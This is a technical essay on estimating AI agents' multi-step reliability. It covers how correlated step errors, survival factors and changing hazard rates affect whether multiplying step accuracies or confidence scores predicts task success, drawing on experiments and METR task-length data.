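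A developer who enters a correlation outside the possible range can get a meaningless result. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) describes a case in which this formula returns a negative probability because someone assigned two events a correlation of −1, which they can't have. If two steps each had an accuracy of 0.30, that correlation would give 0.09 − 0.21 = −0.12.

### More than two steps

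With three or more steps, even the correlations between all pairs of steps don't determine $R$. For example, the outcomes of three steps could depend on two fair coin tosses. Step 1 is right if the first coin lands heads, step 2 if the second does, and step 3 if the coins match. Each step has an accuracy of 0.5, and every pair of steps is independent. But if steps 1 and 2 are right, step 3 must be right too, so $R = 0.25$. If step 3 is instead right when the coins differ, the accuracies and pairwise correlations stay the same, but $R = 0$. The product of the accuracies is 0.125 in both cases.

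Proposition 2 of Lin and colleagues therefore compares each step with the whole prefix before it. It expresses the error of the product exactly:

$$R - \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t = \sum_{k=2}^{T}\Bigl(\prod_{t<k} q_t\Bigr)(q_k - p_k)\Bigl(\prod_{t>k} p_t\Bigr)$$

The left side is the run's reliability minus the product of its $T$ step accuracies $p_t$. The right side comes from replacing the accuracies with survival factors $q_t$ one at a time, starting at the first step, and each term is the change from one replacement. In the term for step $k$, the steps before $k$ already have their survival factors and the steps after $k$ still have their accuracies. The sum starts at step 2 because no earlier error can affect the first step, so $q_1 = p_1$.

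The gap between the two numbers at step $k$ depends on a correlation:

$$q_k - p_k = \rho_k\,\sigma_k\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{R_{k-1}} - 1}$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the outcome at step $k$, as in the two-step formula, and $R_{k-1}$ is the share of runs with no errors before that step. The correlation $\rho_k$ is between whether step $k$ is correct and whether every earlier step was correct. If $\rho_k$ is positive, runs with no earlier errors are more likely to get step $k$ right than runs in general.

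In the earlier two-step example of 1,000 runs, $q_2$ was 0.95 and $p_2$ was 0.895. The gap of 0.055 corresponds to a $\rho_2$ of 0.54. Multiplying the gap by $q_1 = 0.90$ gives 0.0495, which is the amount by which the product of the accuracies was too low.

If no $\rho_k$ is negative, no term in the sum is negative, so $R$ is at least as large as the product. In this sense, positive dependence raises reliability. With three or more steps, positive correlations between individual pairs of steps do not guarantee this bound, because of effects like the one with the two coins.

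Lin and colleagues also derive a simpler limit. The products in the first formula are never larger than 1, so leaving them out gives

$$\Bigl|R - \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Bigr| \le \sum_{k=2}^{T} |q_k - p_k|$$

This bound is useful for short runs but soon becomes too loose as runs get longer. For 20 steps, with accuracies and survival factors of about 0.9 and the same correlation at every step, the bound is 7.97 times the correlation, so it exceeds 1 at a correlation of about 0.13. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so a bound above 1 doesn't rule out any difference between them.

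There are two reasons for this. First, the square root in the formula for the gap grows as clean runs become rarer, from 0.33 at step 2, when 90% of runs are clean, to 2.53 at step 20, when 13.5% are. The same correlation therefore implies a much larger gap late in the run. Second, that late gap affects only the few runs that are still clean, but the simpler bound drops the factor that accounts for this. Restoring the factors gives a difference of about 0.14 instead of more than 1 for the same inputs. This figure is still rough, because accuracies and survival factors can't both be 0.9 when the correlation is positive.

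### Easy and hard tasks

Steps can be linked without any error causing another. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are easy, with an accuracy of 0.99 at every step, and half are hard, with an accuracy of 0.81. Within each group, the steps are independent. The average accuracy is 0.90, and over ten steps the product is $0.90^{10} = 0.35$. The true reliability is the average over the two groups:

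$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.99^{10}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.81^{10}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.904 + 0.122) = 0.51$$

The product is too low because it treats errors as spread evenly across runs. Runs average one error each, but easy runs average 0.1 and hard runs average 1.9. Many errors therefore fall in hard runs that have already failed, where another error doesn't change the outcome.

| Step | Easy tasks among runs still clean before it | Survival factor | Chance of no error so far | Product of accuracies |
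|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.900 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 55% | 0.909 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 69% | 0.934 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 86% | 0.965 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

The survival factor rises from 0.900 to 0.965, although the agent gets no better at either kind of task. Errors occur sooner in the hard runs, so easy runs make up a growing share of those still free of errors. A developer who saw only the survival factors might conclude that the agent improves as it works.

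The correlation between any two steps is only 0.09 here, which would be easy to miss in a small sample. Yet reliability over ten steps is 0.51 with this correlation, compared with 0.35 without it.

The problem disappears if the confidence scores reflect task difficulty. Suppose one scorer always gives 0.90, while another gives 0.99 at every step of an easy task and 0.81 at every step of a hard one. Both are perfectly calibrated for single steps. The first scorer's product is 0.35 for every run, while the second's is 0.904 for easy runs and 0.122 for hard runs. The second scorer's products are correct for each group and average 0.51.

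The product rule works if step errors are independent given the information the scorer uses, even if they are correlated across all runs. Multiplying the scores is correct when they account for whatever makes a run hard; otherwise, the product is too low on average.

Proposition 2 itself concerns step accuracies and not reported confidences. Lin and colleagues separate the two sources of error with an identity:

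$$\prod_t c_t - R = \Bigl(\prod_t c_t - \prod_t p_t\Bigr) - \Bigl(R - \prod_t p_t\Bigr)$$

The first bracket is the product of the reported confidences over the run minus the product of the step accuracies. The second is the effect of dependence. If a third scorer reported 0.97 at every step of every task, its product would be 0.74, which is 0.22 above the true 0.51. The first bracket adds 0.39 and the second subtracts 0.16, so dependence hides part of the overconfidence. When a product of confidences is too high and the dependence is positive, dependence can't be the cause, and the developer should check the scores.

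### The claim that linked errors make runs less reliable

Popular articles often say that the product of step accuracies is optimistic because correlated errors lower the actual success rate. In *Compound failure*, Kowal calls the product "the rosy case" because it assumes independence, and writes that correlation will lower the total further. The website Brain Drip argues that if an agent misidentifies the cause of a bug, each later action builds on the misdiagnosis, so accuracy after an error drops below $p$ and the success rate falls below $p^n$.

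The premise is plausible but the conclusion doesn't follow. With $b_t$ for the accuracy at step $t$ in runs that have already gone wrong, the step accuracy is

$$p_t = R_{t-1}\,q_t + (1-R_{t-1})\,b_t$$

If $b_t$ is below the average $p_t$, then $q_t$ must be above $p_t$. Clean runs are therefore more reliable than the step accuracy suggests, and under absorbing failure only clean runs can still succeed.

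The next table keeps the survival factor at 0.95 for ten steps and varies only how badly an agent does after its first error.

| Accuracy after an error | Step accuracy at step 10 | Product of step accuracies | True reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (no effect) | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

When one error leads to others, the later errors lower the step accuracies and therefore their product. They don't change the reliability, because the runs they occur in have already failed. The product becomes a worse estimate of reliability because it counts these later errors as new risks to error-free runs.

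Research papers can contain the same mistake. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which studies how agent reliability falls on long tasks, derives an upper limit for the chance that all $T$ steps succeed when errors are positively correlated. With $\epsilon$ for the error rate and $\kappa$ for the covariance between any two errors, the limit is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\epsilon T - \frac{\kappa\,T(T-1)}{2}\Bigr)$$

For the easy and hard tasks, $\epsilon = 0.10$, $T = 10$ and $\kappa = 0.0081$, so the supposed upper limit on reliability is 0.26, but the true reliability is 0.51.

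The derivation starts correctly. Positive correlation increases the variance of the number of wrong steps per run, here from 0.90 to 1.63. But a larger variance around the same average means that some runs have many errors and more runs have none. The sign is easiest to check with two steps, for which

$$\Pr(\text{both right}) = 1 - \epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2 + \Pr(\text{both wrong})$$

With fixed error rates, the more often the two steps are wrong together, the more often they are right together.

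Correlated errors harm systems that rely on redundancy, such as a majority vote, where a correct copy of a model is outvoted only if the others are wrong at the same time. Some articles apply this lesson to chains of steps. tianpan.co's *The Compound Accuracy Problem* (2026) argues that the success rate is lower than $p^n$ because three copies of a model may agree on the same wrong answer. That is a good argument against trusting a majority vote, but $p^n$ describes a sequence in which every step has to be right.

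*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example with both effects. Two steps each fail about 5% of the time, and their errors are positively correlated. If one failure is enough to ruin the run, the run fails with probability 0.083, 15% lower than with independent errors. If the steps are backups for each other, so that the system fails only when both do, it fails with probability 0.017, 6.7 times as high as with independent errors. The expected number of failed steps is the same whether the errors are correlated or independent.

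In the million-step Hanoi run of Meyerson and colleagues, the votes on each move were backups for one another, so shared mistakes among the votes would have made that move less likely to be correct. The moves formed a chain, so at the same error rates per move, more runs would have been free of mistakes if the mistakes had been concentrated in fewer runs.

Linked errors can still make a chain less reliable than the product if the dependence is negative, as with the code that works only once. A shared budget of time or tool calls could have the same effect if getting early steps right uses up what later steps need. Wang and colleagues are therefore right that dependence can move the chance of an all-correct run well above or well below $p^N$. If agents can repair their errors, what happens after an error matters again, because an agent confused by its first mistake will repair fewer errors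 and succeed less often.

Part of the popular claim may come from measuring $p$ on short, separate tasks. If the agent becomes less accurate as its history grows, the survival factors in a long run fall below the measured $p$, and the run can do worse than $p$ predicts. This loss of reliability comes from the length of the run and would occur even if the errors were independent.

### Which accuracy to multiply

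When multiplying step accuracies, a developer should measure each one only on runs in which all earlier steps were correct. For step 7, these are the runs in which steps 1 to 6 were all correct.

The measured accuracy also depends on how the prefixes became clean. A tester could write a correct prefix for every task, start the agent from there and record its next step. This provides plenty of data even for late steps, which few runs reach without an error. At step 10 of the easy and hard tasks, half of these written prefixes would belong to hard tasks, and the measured accuracy would be 0.90. Among the prefixes that the agent completes correctly by itself, only 14% belong to hard tasks, and the accuracy is 0.965. Multiplying the accuracies measured from written prefixes would give 0.35 again.

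The shortcut works if the developer multiplies within each task first, then averages the products over tasks. Meyerson and colleagues could use supplied positions safely because they had only one puzzle, and its error rate hardly varied. With a mixed set of tasks, averaging first loses track of which errors belong to the same task.

For a single run, the corresponding quantity is the chance that the next step goes wrong, given everything in the run so far and assuming that no earlier step was wrong. Lin and colleagues call this the history-conditioned hazard. A scorer for the product rule should estimate one minus this number. Asking an agent "How likely is this action to be correct?" leaves unclear whether its answer should include doubts about earlier steps. Adding "assuming that everything so far is correct" specifies the right quantity, although the agent may not estimate it accurately.

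The scores in run A hint at whether they are accuracies over all runs or survival factors. The confidence is 0.60 at step 4 and returns to 0.97 at step 5. If 0.97 were the accuracy of step 5 over all runs, step 5 would have to be right in at least 92.5% of the runs in which step 4 was wrong, because runs with a correct step 4 could contribute at most 0.60 of the 0.97. That is believable if step 5 has little to do with step 4. If step 5 uses the result of step 4, the 0.97 makes more sense as a survival factor, and it is then right to multiply it by the 0.60.

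## How step errors behave in real agents

If an agent gets 95% of its steps right, a developer might estimate its chance of completing 20 steps at $0.95^{20}$, or 0.36. This calculation assumes that the error rate is constant, so step 20 is no riskier than step 1, and that errors are independent, so one mistake doesn't make another more likely. Experiments with language models contradict both assumptions, and each violation affects the estimate differently.

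### Origins of the argument

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell studied programs that learn to act by copying an expert, such as one that learns to steer from a human driver. Such a program trains only on situations the expert encounters. Its first mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it may keep making mistakes. Ross and Bagnell proved that if the program errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the expert's situations, its expected total loss over $T$ steps can grow with $\epsilon T^2$ instead of $\epsilon T$.

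With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, the program makes an average of 0.1 mistakes per run if mistakes don't spread. If the first mistake spoils every later step, the average is 4.9. But the chance of at least one mistake is about 10% in both cases. Only the number of wrong steps grows quadratically, so this growth matters little for a task that one wrong step ruins.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, applied a similar idea to language models in a March 2023 talk, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If each token has probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. For $e = 0.001$, this probability is 37% after 1,000 tokens and 0.005% after 10,000.

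The usual reply is that a model can notice a mistake and correct it, so a wrong token need not be fatal. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, also point out that the formula has an encouraging side. If every step is correct with probability $p$, the number of steps an agent can complete with success rate $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success rate of one half, this gives a task length of 7 steps at a step accuracy of 0.90, 69 steps at 0.99 and 693 steps at 0.999. Raising step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the feasible task ten times as long, although the improvement looks negligible on a test of single steps.

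### A running total and planted mistakes

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether step accuracy stays constant. Their prompt listed 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and in the main experiment the models answered without writing any reasoning.

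All the models except the two smallest, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best one, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 0.99 per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake. Qwen3-32B's survival factors over those 15 turns must have averaged less than about 0.955. The first was close to 1, so the hazard rose during the run. Some of the mistakes were answers in the wrong format, which also counted as errors.

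The models stayed close to perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. They had trouble when they had to look up a number and update the total at the same time.

Average accuracy per turn also fell as runs went on. The cause could be the growing text or the model's own earlier mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

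Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors into the history, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

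Larger models stayed accurate over longer runs. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But errors planted in the history lowered their accuracy too, so increasing model size did not eliminate self-conditioning.

Self-conditioning lowers accuracy only after a run's first mistake, so it can't explain why so few runs of Qwen3-32B reached turn 15 without one. The cause was the rising chance of a mistake in runs that were still clean. But self-conditioning does make the product of step accuracies too low an estimate of the share of clean runs.

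When the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, however, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, and that each turn starts afresh because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The researchers read the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

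Simpler remedies worked less well. Gemma3 models prompted to write out their reasoning, without this special training, still conditioned on planted errors. Asking models to recheck their total each turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped because the latest total contains everything the next turn needs, which is seldom true of an agent's history.

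Thinking also increased how many numbers a model could add in a single turn. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed beyond six. With written reasoning and a required accuracy of 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If one wrong addition makes the final total wrong, GPT-5's result requires an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per addition. LeCun's formula is compatible with this if $e$ is small enough. It implies failure on long answers only if $e$ can't keep falling, and nothing in the formula prevents $e$ from falling further.

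The running total is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also searched another group's annotated failures on more realistic tasks for runs in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, resemble self-conditioning, as do 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld. These shares are much weaker evidence than the experiment, because an agent may repeat itself when it is stuck on a task it can't solve, and nobody added or removed errors to test whether earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

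### Dependence on chained questions and in ALFWorld

Lin and colleagues first measured how strongly errors are linked in chains of four unrelated questions, where there was little to link them. They counted a chain as correct if all four answers were. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The model answered them either in one conversation or in separate ones, with 150 chains for each of the four combinations.

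In three of the four combinations, the correlation between errors was close to zero. For mathematics problems in one conversation, it was 0.089 (95% interval 0.023 to 0.159). Lin and colleagues acknowledge that one barely positive result out of four tests is weak evidence. If the effect is real, models may carry something over from one piece of reasoning to the next.

The product of the stated confidences was far too high on these chains, but dependence did not cause this. The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers and between 0.36 and 0.53 for the product. In the combination with correlated errors, overconfidence in single answers raised the product by 0.468, and dependence reduced the overestimate by 0.048, to about 0.42.

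Each step in an agent's run depends on earlier ones, unlike in a chain of unrelated questions, so Lin and colleagues repeated the measurement in ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 51% of 512 runs across 134 games, and Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 32% of 416 runs across the same games. Both are small open models, so stronger agents may behave differently.

ALFWorld includes a planner that can calculate the shortest remaining route to the goal from any state, so every step could be labelled automatically under three definitions of a correct step. The table shows $\rho_k$ from the last section, the correlation between a step being correct and all earlier steps being correct. Lin and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same game, so differences in difficulty between games don't contribute to the correlation.

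| A step is correct if | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| it doesn't lengthen the remaining route | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| the game allows the action | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| it shortens the remaining route | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

The estimates are all positive, but their size depends heavily on the definition of a correct step. The most lenient definition is poorly suited to measuring dependence because about 96% of steps satisfy it, which leaves few errors to correlate. Under this definition, Qwen's estimate is 0.035 when only repeated runs of the same game are compared and 0.079 without that restriction, so much of the apparent link between errors in the higher figure comes from mixing easy and hard games.

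Even a correlation of 0.178 can make an agent about three times as likely to get the next step wrong if it has already made a mistake. For example, if the step accuracy is 0.90 and half of the runs are still clean, the formula from the last section gives an accuracy of 0.953 in clean runs and 0.847 in runs that already contain an error.

For Qwen under the lenient definition, Lin and colleagues compared the product of the step accuracies with the actual share of error-free runs.

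| Steps | Product of step accuracies | Share of runs without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.490 | 0.622 |
| 50 | 0.139 | 0.274 |

The product was about 0.13 too low in both rows, and at 50 steps that error is half of the true figure. Each row includes only the runs that reached that row's step count. Runs that succeeded early drop out, so the second row covers harder games than the first, and comparing the two can't establish whether the hazard changed.

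Lin and colleagues also found that the first error came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen and about a fifth for Llama. The agents' stated confidence in those actions averaged 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama, so the first wrong step usually did not look doubtful. In about 60% of the runs with an error, the remaining route later became as short as it had been before the mistake. Yet only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error succeeded, and 8% of Llama's. Error-free runs succeeded about 78% of the time for Qwen and 71% for Llama, calculated from the published counts.

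Lin and colleagues conclude that agents often undo the damage but spend too much of their step limit doing so. That is plausible, but runs with errors also come disproportionately from hard games, which the agent might have failed anyway. Treating an error as an absorbing failure was still a better approximation here than the 60% recovery rate suggests. The lenient definition has the opposite problem, since 22% of Qwen's error-free runs still failed. An agent can use up all 50 steps without ever moving further from its goal.

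### Success rates by task length

Few agent logs have a label for each step. Success rates on tasks of different lengths are more common. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by the time a human needs to complete it, and reports the length at which an agent succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard of failing for each minute a human would take to do the task. Success would then decline exponentially with task length, and METR's 50% length would be the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length would square the probability of success. A constant hazard would follow if long tasks consisted of many subtasks that all had to succeed.

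The proposal predicts that the task length for 80% success should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 = 0.32$ times the length for 50%. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given how noisy the data are.

Gus Hamilton then fitted a more flexible curve from survival analysis, the Weibull distribution:

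$$S(t) = \exp\bigl(-(t/s)^{\kappa}\bigr)$$

Here $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$, and $s$ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if the shape $\kappa$ is 1, falls during the task if $\kappa$ is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and a value of about 0.37 for humans. These results changed Ord's mind, and he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, posted in February 2026, that the consistency across models had convinced him.

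The shape matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% length. The next table shows what different shape values imply for an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks.

| Shape $\kappa$ | Hazard | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 4 hours | Length for 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | falling | 0.74 | 0.20 | 3 seconds |
| 1 | constant | 0.84 | 0.06 | 52 seconds |
| 2 | rising | 0.96 | 0.00002 | 7 minutes |

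The figures in the last column are uncertain. Ord notes that the log-logistic, the type of curve METR uses, fits about as well as the Weibull but gives a 99% length 20 times as long.

### Why a falling curve doesn't mean a falling hazard

If the hazard really fell during a task, an agent that got through the first half would be more reliable in the second. But the success curve combines easy and hard tasks, and such a mix can make a constant hazard appear to fall, as in the last section's example. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

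Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the curve alone can't settle the matter. METR's log-logistic curve has the form

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% length and $\beta$ determines how steeply success declines. The case $\beta = 1$ is easy to check. Suppose every task has its own constant hazard $\lambda$, and these hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean $1/h$. The average success rate on tasks of length $t$ is then

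$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, h e^{-h\lambda}\, d\lambda = \frac{h}{h+t} = \frac{1}{1+t/h}$$

This is exactly METR's curve. The hazard calculated from it is $1/(h+t)$, so with $h = 60$ minutes the hazard appears to halve over the first hour, even though it stays constant within each task.

Zhao's general result covers hazards that change within a task. Let $k$ be the shape of the hazard within each task, defined like $\kappa$. If tasks can differ in difficulty by any factor, a log-logistic curve with steepness $\beta$ can come from any $k$ that is at least $\beta$. Likewise, a fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 shows only that $k$ is at least 0.6. So Hamilton's results are compatible with a falling hazard, Ord's original constant hazard, or a rising hazard. Zhao got a fitted shape of 0.53 in a simulation with a constant hazard and mixed difficulty.

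### What repeated runs add

Running the same agent several times on each task shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty. At a given success rate, repeated runs agree more often when the tasks differ more. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time. If all tasks are equally hard, two runs of one task both succeed 25% of the time. If half the tasks are trivial and half are impossible, both runs succeed 50% of the time.

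In Zhao's model, one run of a task succeeds with probability $\exp(-Z(t/s)^k)$, where $Z$ is the task's difficulty. If the runs are independent once the task is fixed, both succeed with the square of this probability. Squaring doubles the exponent, which has the same effect as making the task $2^{1/k}$ times as long:

$$\Pr(\text{both runs succeed at length } t) = S\bigl(2^{1/k}\,t\bigr)$$

If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are as risky as one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard rises with $k = 2$, they are only as risky as one 85-minute run, because neither run reaches the second hour, when the hazard is higher.

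For a curve with $\beta = 0.8$, a single run at the 50% length succeeds half the time whatever $k$ is. The chance that two runs both succeed is 0.33 for $k = 0.8$, 0.36 for $k = 1$ and 0.43 for $k = 2$. High agreement between runs therefore indicates that the hazard rises within each task and that differences in difficulty between tasks are large enough to hide the rise.

Zhao cites Drew Nguyen and William Fithian's analysis of METR's data, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected under independence. Zhao then estimated $1/k$ for each model in two public releases of the data, which have 170 and 228 tasks. The hazard rises over time when $1/k$ is below 1 and falls when it is above 1.

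No model had a 95% interval entirely above 1, so the data provide no evidence that the hazard falls. In the older release, the intervals for the five strongest models were all entirely below 1. The estimate for GPT-5 was 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54), and 0.30 corresponds to a $k$ of about 3.3. These estimates use only pairs of runs from different batches, because runs started together may fail together because of a server problem, for example. That would make them agree more and wrongly suggest a rising hazard.

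The results from the newer release are less clear. Only five of its ten strongest models had enough runs in different batches, and three of those five had intervals below 1. With all pairs of runs, nine of the ten had intervals below 1, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured rather than estimated human times. This result is hard to rely on because it depends so much on how METR obtained those times.

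Zhao lists several other assumptions that can't be confirmed from the data: the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, METR's choice of tasks to repeat doesn't depend on difficulty in a way that varies with length, and the curve is log-logistic. The intervals are also not corrected for the number of models and variants tested.

The biggest assumption is that a four-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for three more hours. This can't be tested on METR's data, which include no task at two lengths. If it is false, a $k$ above 1 may only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs, and the hazard could be constant from the first step to the last. METR's curves therefore give developers no reason to trust an agent more once it is far into a task. The curves also don't give the survival factor of a particular step, which has to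 come from the agent's own logs.

### Running the checks on an agent's own logs

The checks require several runs of each task, with the start time and outcome of each run and a label for each step. Lin and colleagues had three or four runs per game. The analysis is worth repeating with both a stricter and a more lenient definition of a correct step, because Lin and colleagues' results changed so much with the definition.

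The hazard at a given position is the chance that a step contains the run's first error, given that no earlier step had an error. It can be estimated for blocks of steps, such as 1 to 5 and 6 to 10, by dividing the number of first errors in each block by the number of steps that began with no earlier error. If there are 40 first errors in 900 such steps early on and 6 in 300 later, the hazard appears to fall from 4.4% to 2.0%. If the fall disappears when the count is repeated within groups of similar tasks, it came from hard tasks dropping out of the count early. The groups should be based on something known before the run, such as the type of task, and not on whether the run succeeded, because success itself depends on the errors being counted.

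Comparing runs that have no errors so far with runs that do shows how accuracy at each step differs after an error. For example, if 120 of 200 runs have no errors before step 6, and 114 of those 120 get step 6 right while 60 of the other 80 do, the survival factor is 0.95, the accuracy after an error is 0.75 and the overall step accuracy is 0.87. The correlation $\rho_6$ between having no earlier errors and getting step 6 right is 0.29. Making the same comparison within each task shows how much of this correlation remains when difficulty is fixed.

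Errors cluster in the same runs if the product of the step accuracies up to a given step is well below the share of runs with no errors up to that step. Both figures should include only runs that lasted that long. An interval for the difference should come from resampling whole tasks with all their runs, as Lin and colleagues did with games, because resampling single runs would treat repeats of one task as separate evidence.

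**Agreement between runs.** For a task with $n$ runs and $y$ successes, the share of pairs in which both runs succeeded is

$$\frac{y(y-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If tasks vary in difficulty, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed, averaged over all tasks, is higher than the square of the overall success rate. For the easy and hard tasks from the last section, the two values are 0.42 and 0.26. This comparison needs no step labels, and it works better with runs started at different times. Tasks that every run passes or every run fails have to stay in the data, because dropping them removes evidence of mixed difficulty. Zhao found that dropping them biased the estimate of $1/k$ upwards, towards a falling hazard.

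If the environment can be reset, a developer can start the agent from an error-free prefix and from one of the same length that contains planted mistakes, then compare accuracy on the next step. In many tasks a mistake also changes the environment, so it helps to include some mistakes that the agent has already repaired. If accuracy drops even when the mistake has been repaired, the record of the mistake is the cause, and the developer can try removing failed attempts from the agent's context. If accuracy is just as low after a long error-free prefix, the length of the history is the more likely cause.

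## Choosing between product, minimum, mean and last step

A score of 0.97 for step 5 of run A could be the chance that step 5 is right if the first four steps were, or the chance that the whole run will succeed. A developer has to find out which before choosing a rule, because multiplying the scores works for the first kind but fails badly for the second.

### Factors and forecasts

A score is a *factor* if it estimates a step's survival factor, and factors can be multiplied. A score is a *forecast* if it estimates the chance that the whole run will succeed. Successive forecasts estimate the same quantity, each using more information than the last.

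Suppose a scorer gives a six-step run the forecasts of success 0.50, 0.55, 0.30, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. The agent edited the wrong file at step 3, then undid the edit, fixed the right file and passed most of its tests. The product of the six forecasts is 0.03, the minimum is 0.30, the mean is 0.60 and the last is 0.90. If the forecasts are accurate, the run's chance of success is 0.90. The forecast of 0.30 was also accurate at the time, because 30% of runs that look like this one after step 3 succeed. The later steps showed that this run was probably one of them.

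An accurate forecast at step $t$ is $F_t = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$, the probability that the whole run succeeds given the history $h_t$. That history includes all earlier histories, so the earlier forecasts add no information. Multiplying the forecasts counts the same doubt many times. For example, if ten forecasts each give the run a 0.80 chance of success, their product is only 0.11.

How a developer trains a scorer largely determines whether it judges the current step or forecasts whether the solution will reach the right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) call the first kind of scorer a reward model and the second a value model. A scorer learns to judge steps from examples that people or a language model have labeled right or wrong, step by step. It learns to forecast from *Monte Carlo estimation*, in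 which a program completes the solution several times from a given step and records the share of attempts that reach the right answer. For forecasts, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues advise against both the product and the minimum and recommend the last step's score, which their experiments support.

Some training methods fall in between. In one version, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues labelled a step correct if at least one of eight attempts from it succeeded, which approximates the survival definition of a correct step. They also removed every step after the first wrong one from the training data, so the scorer learned only from steps with no wrong step before them. Its scores should therefore be closer to factors. But the labels are unreliable on hard problems. If each attempt from a sound step succeeds 10% of the time, all eight fail 43% of the time, and the step is labelled wrong.

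An agent's stated confidence can apply to a single step or forecast the outcome of the whole run, depending on whether the agent sees its earlier confidences. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, treats the last score as a summary of the whole run when the agent sees its earlier ones, which makes that score a forecast.

A developer can check which kind of score an agent produces by looking in its logs at runs whose first step scored about 0.97. If about 97% of those runs succeeded, the score behaves like a forecast of the whole run's success. If about 97% got the first step right but far fewer succeeded, it behaves like a factor in a product. If neither figure is close to 97%, the scores need correcting before any rule can turn them into a probability.

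The latest forecast can also be wrong. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents on long tasks stated an average confidence of 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

Other scores are not probabilities. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the scores of models trained to classify steps as right or wrong, but takes the minimum for models whose scores can be any real number. Multiplying such numbers can rank a worse run above a better one, since two scores of −2 have a product of 4 and two scores of 1 have a product of only 1. Taking the minimum requires only that higher scores are better and that scores are comparable across steps.

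### Three runs in opposite orders

The rest of the comparison treats the scores as factors unless stated otherwise. Run B has ten steps at 0.92, and run C has forty steps at 0.97. The table also includes the geometric mean, which is the product raised to the power $1/T$.

| Rule | Run A | Run B | Run C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.456 | 0.434 | 0.296 | A, B, C |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.97 | C, B, A |
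| Mean | 0.933 | 0.92 | 0.97 | C, A, B |
| Geometric mean | 0.925 | 0.92 | 0.97 | C, A, B |
| Last step | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 | A and C tied, B |

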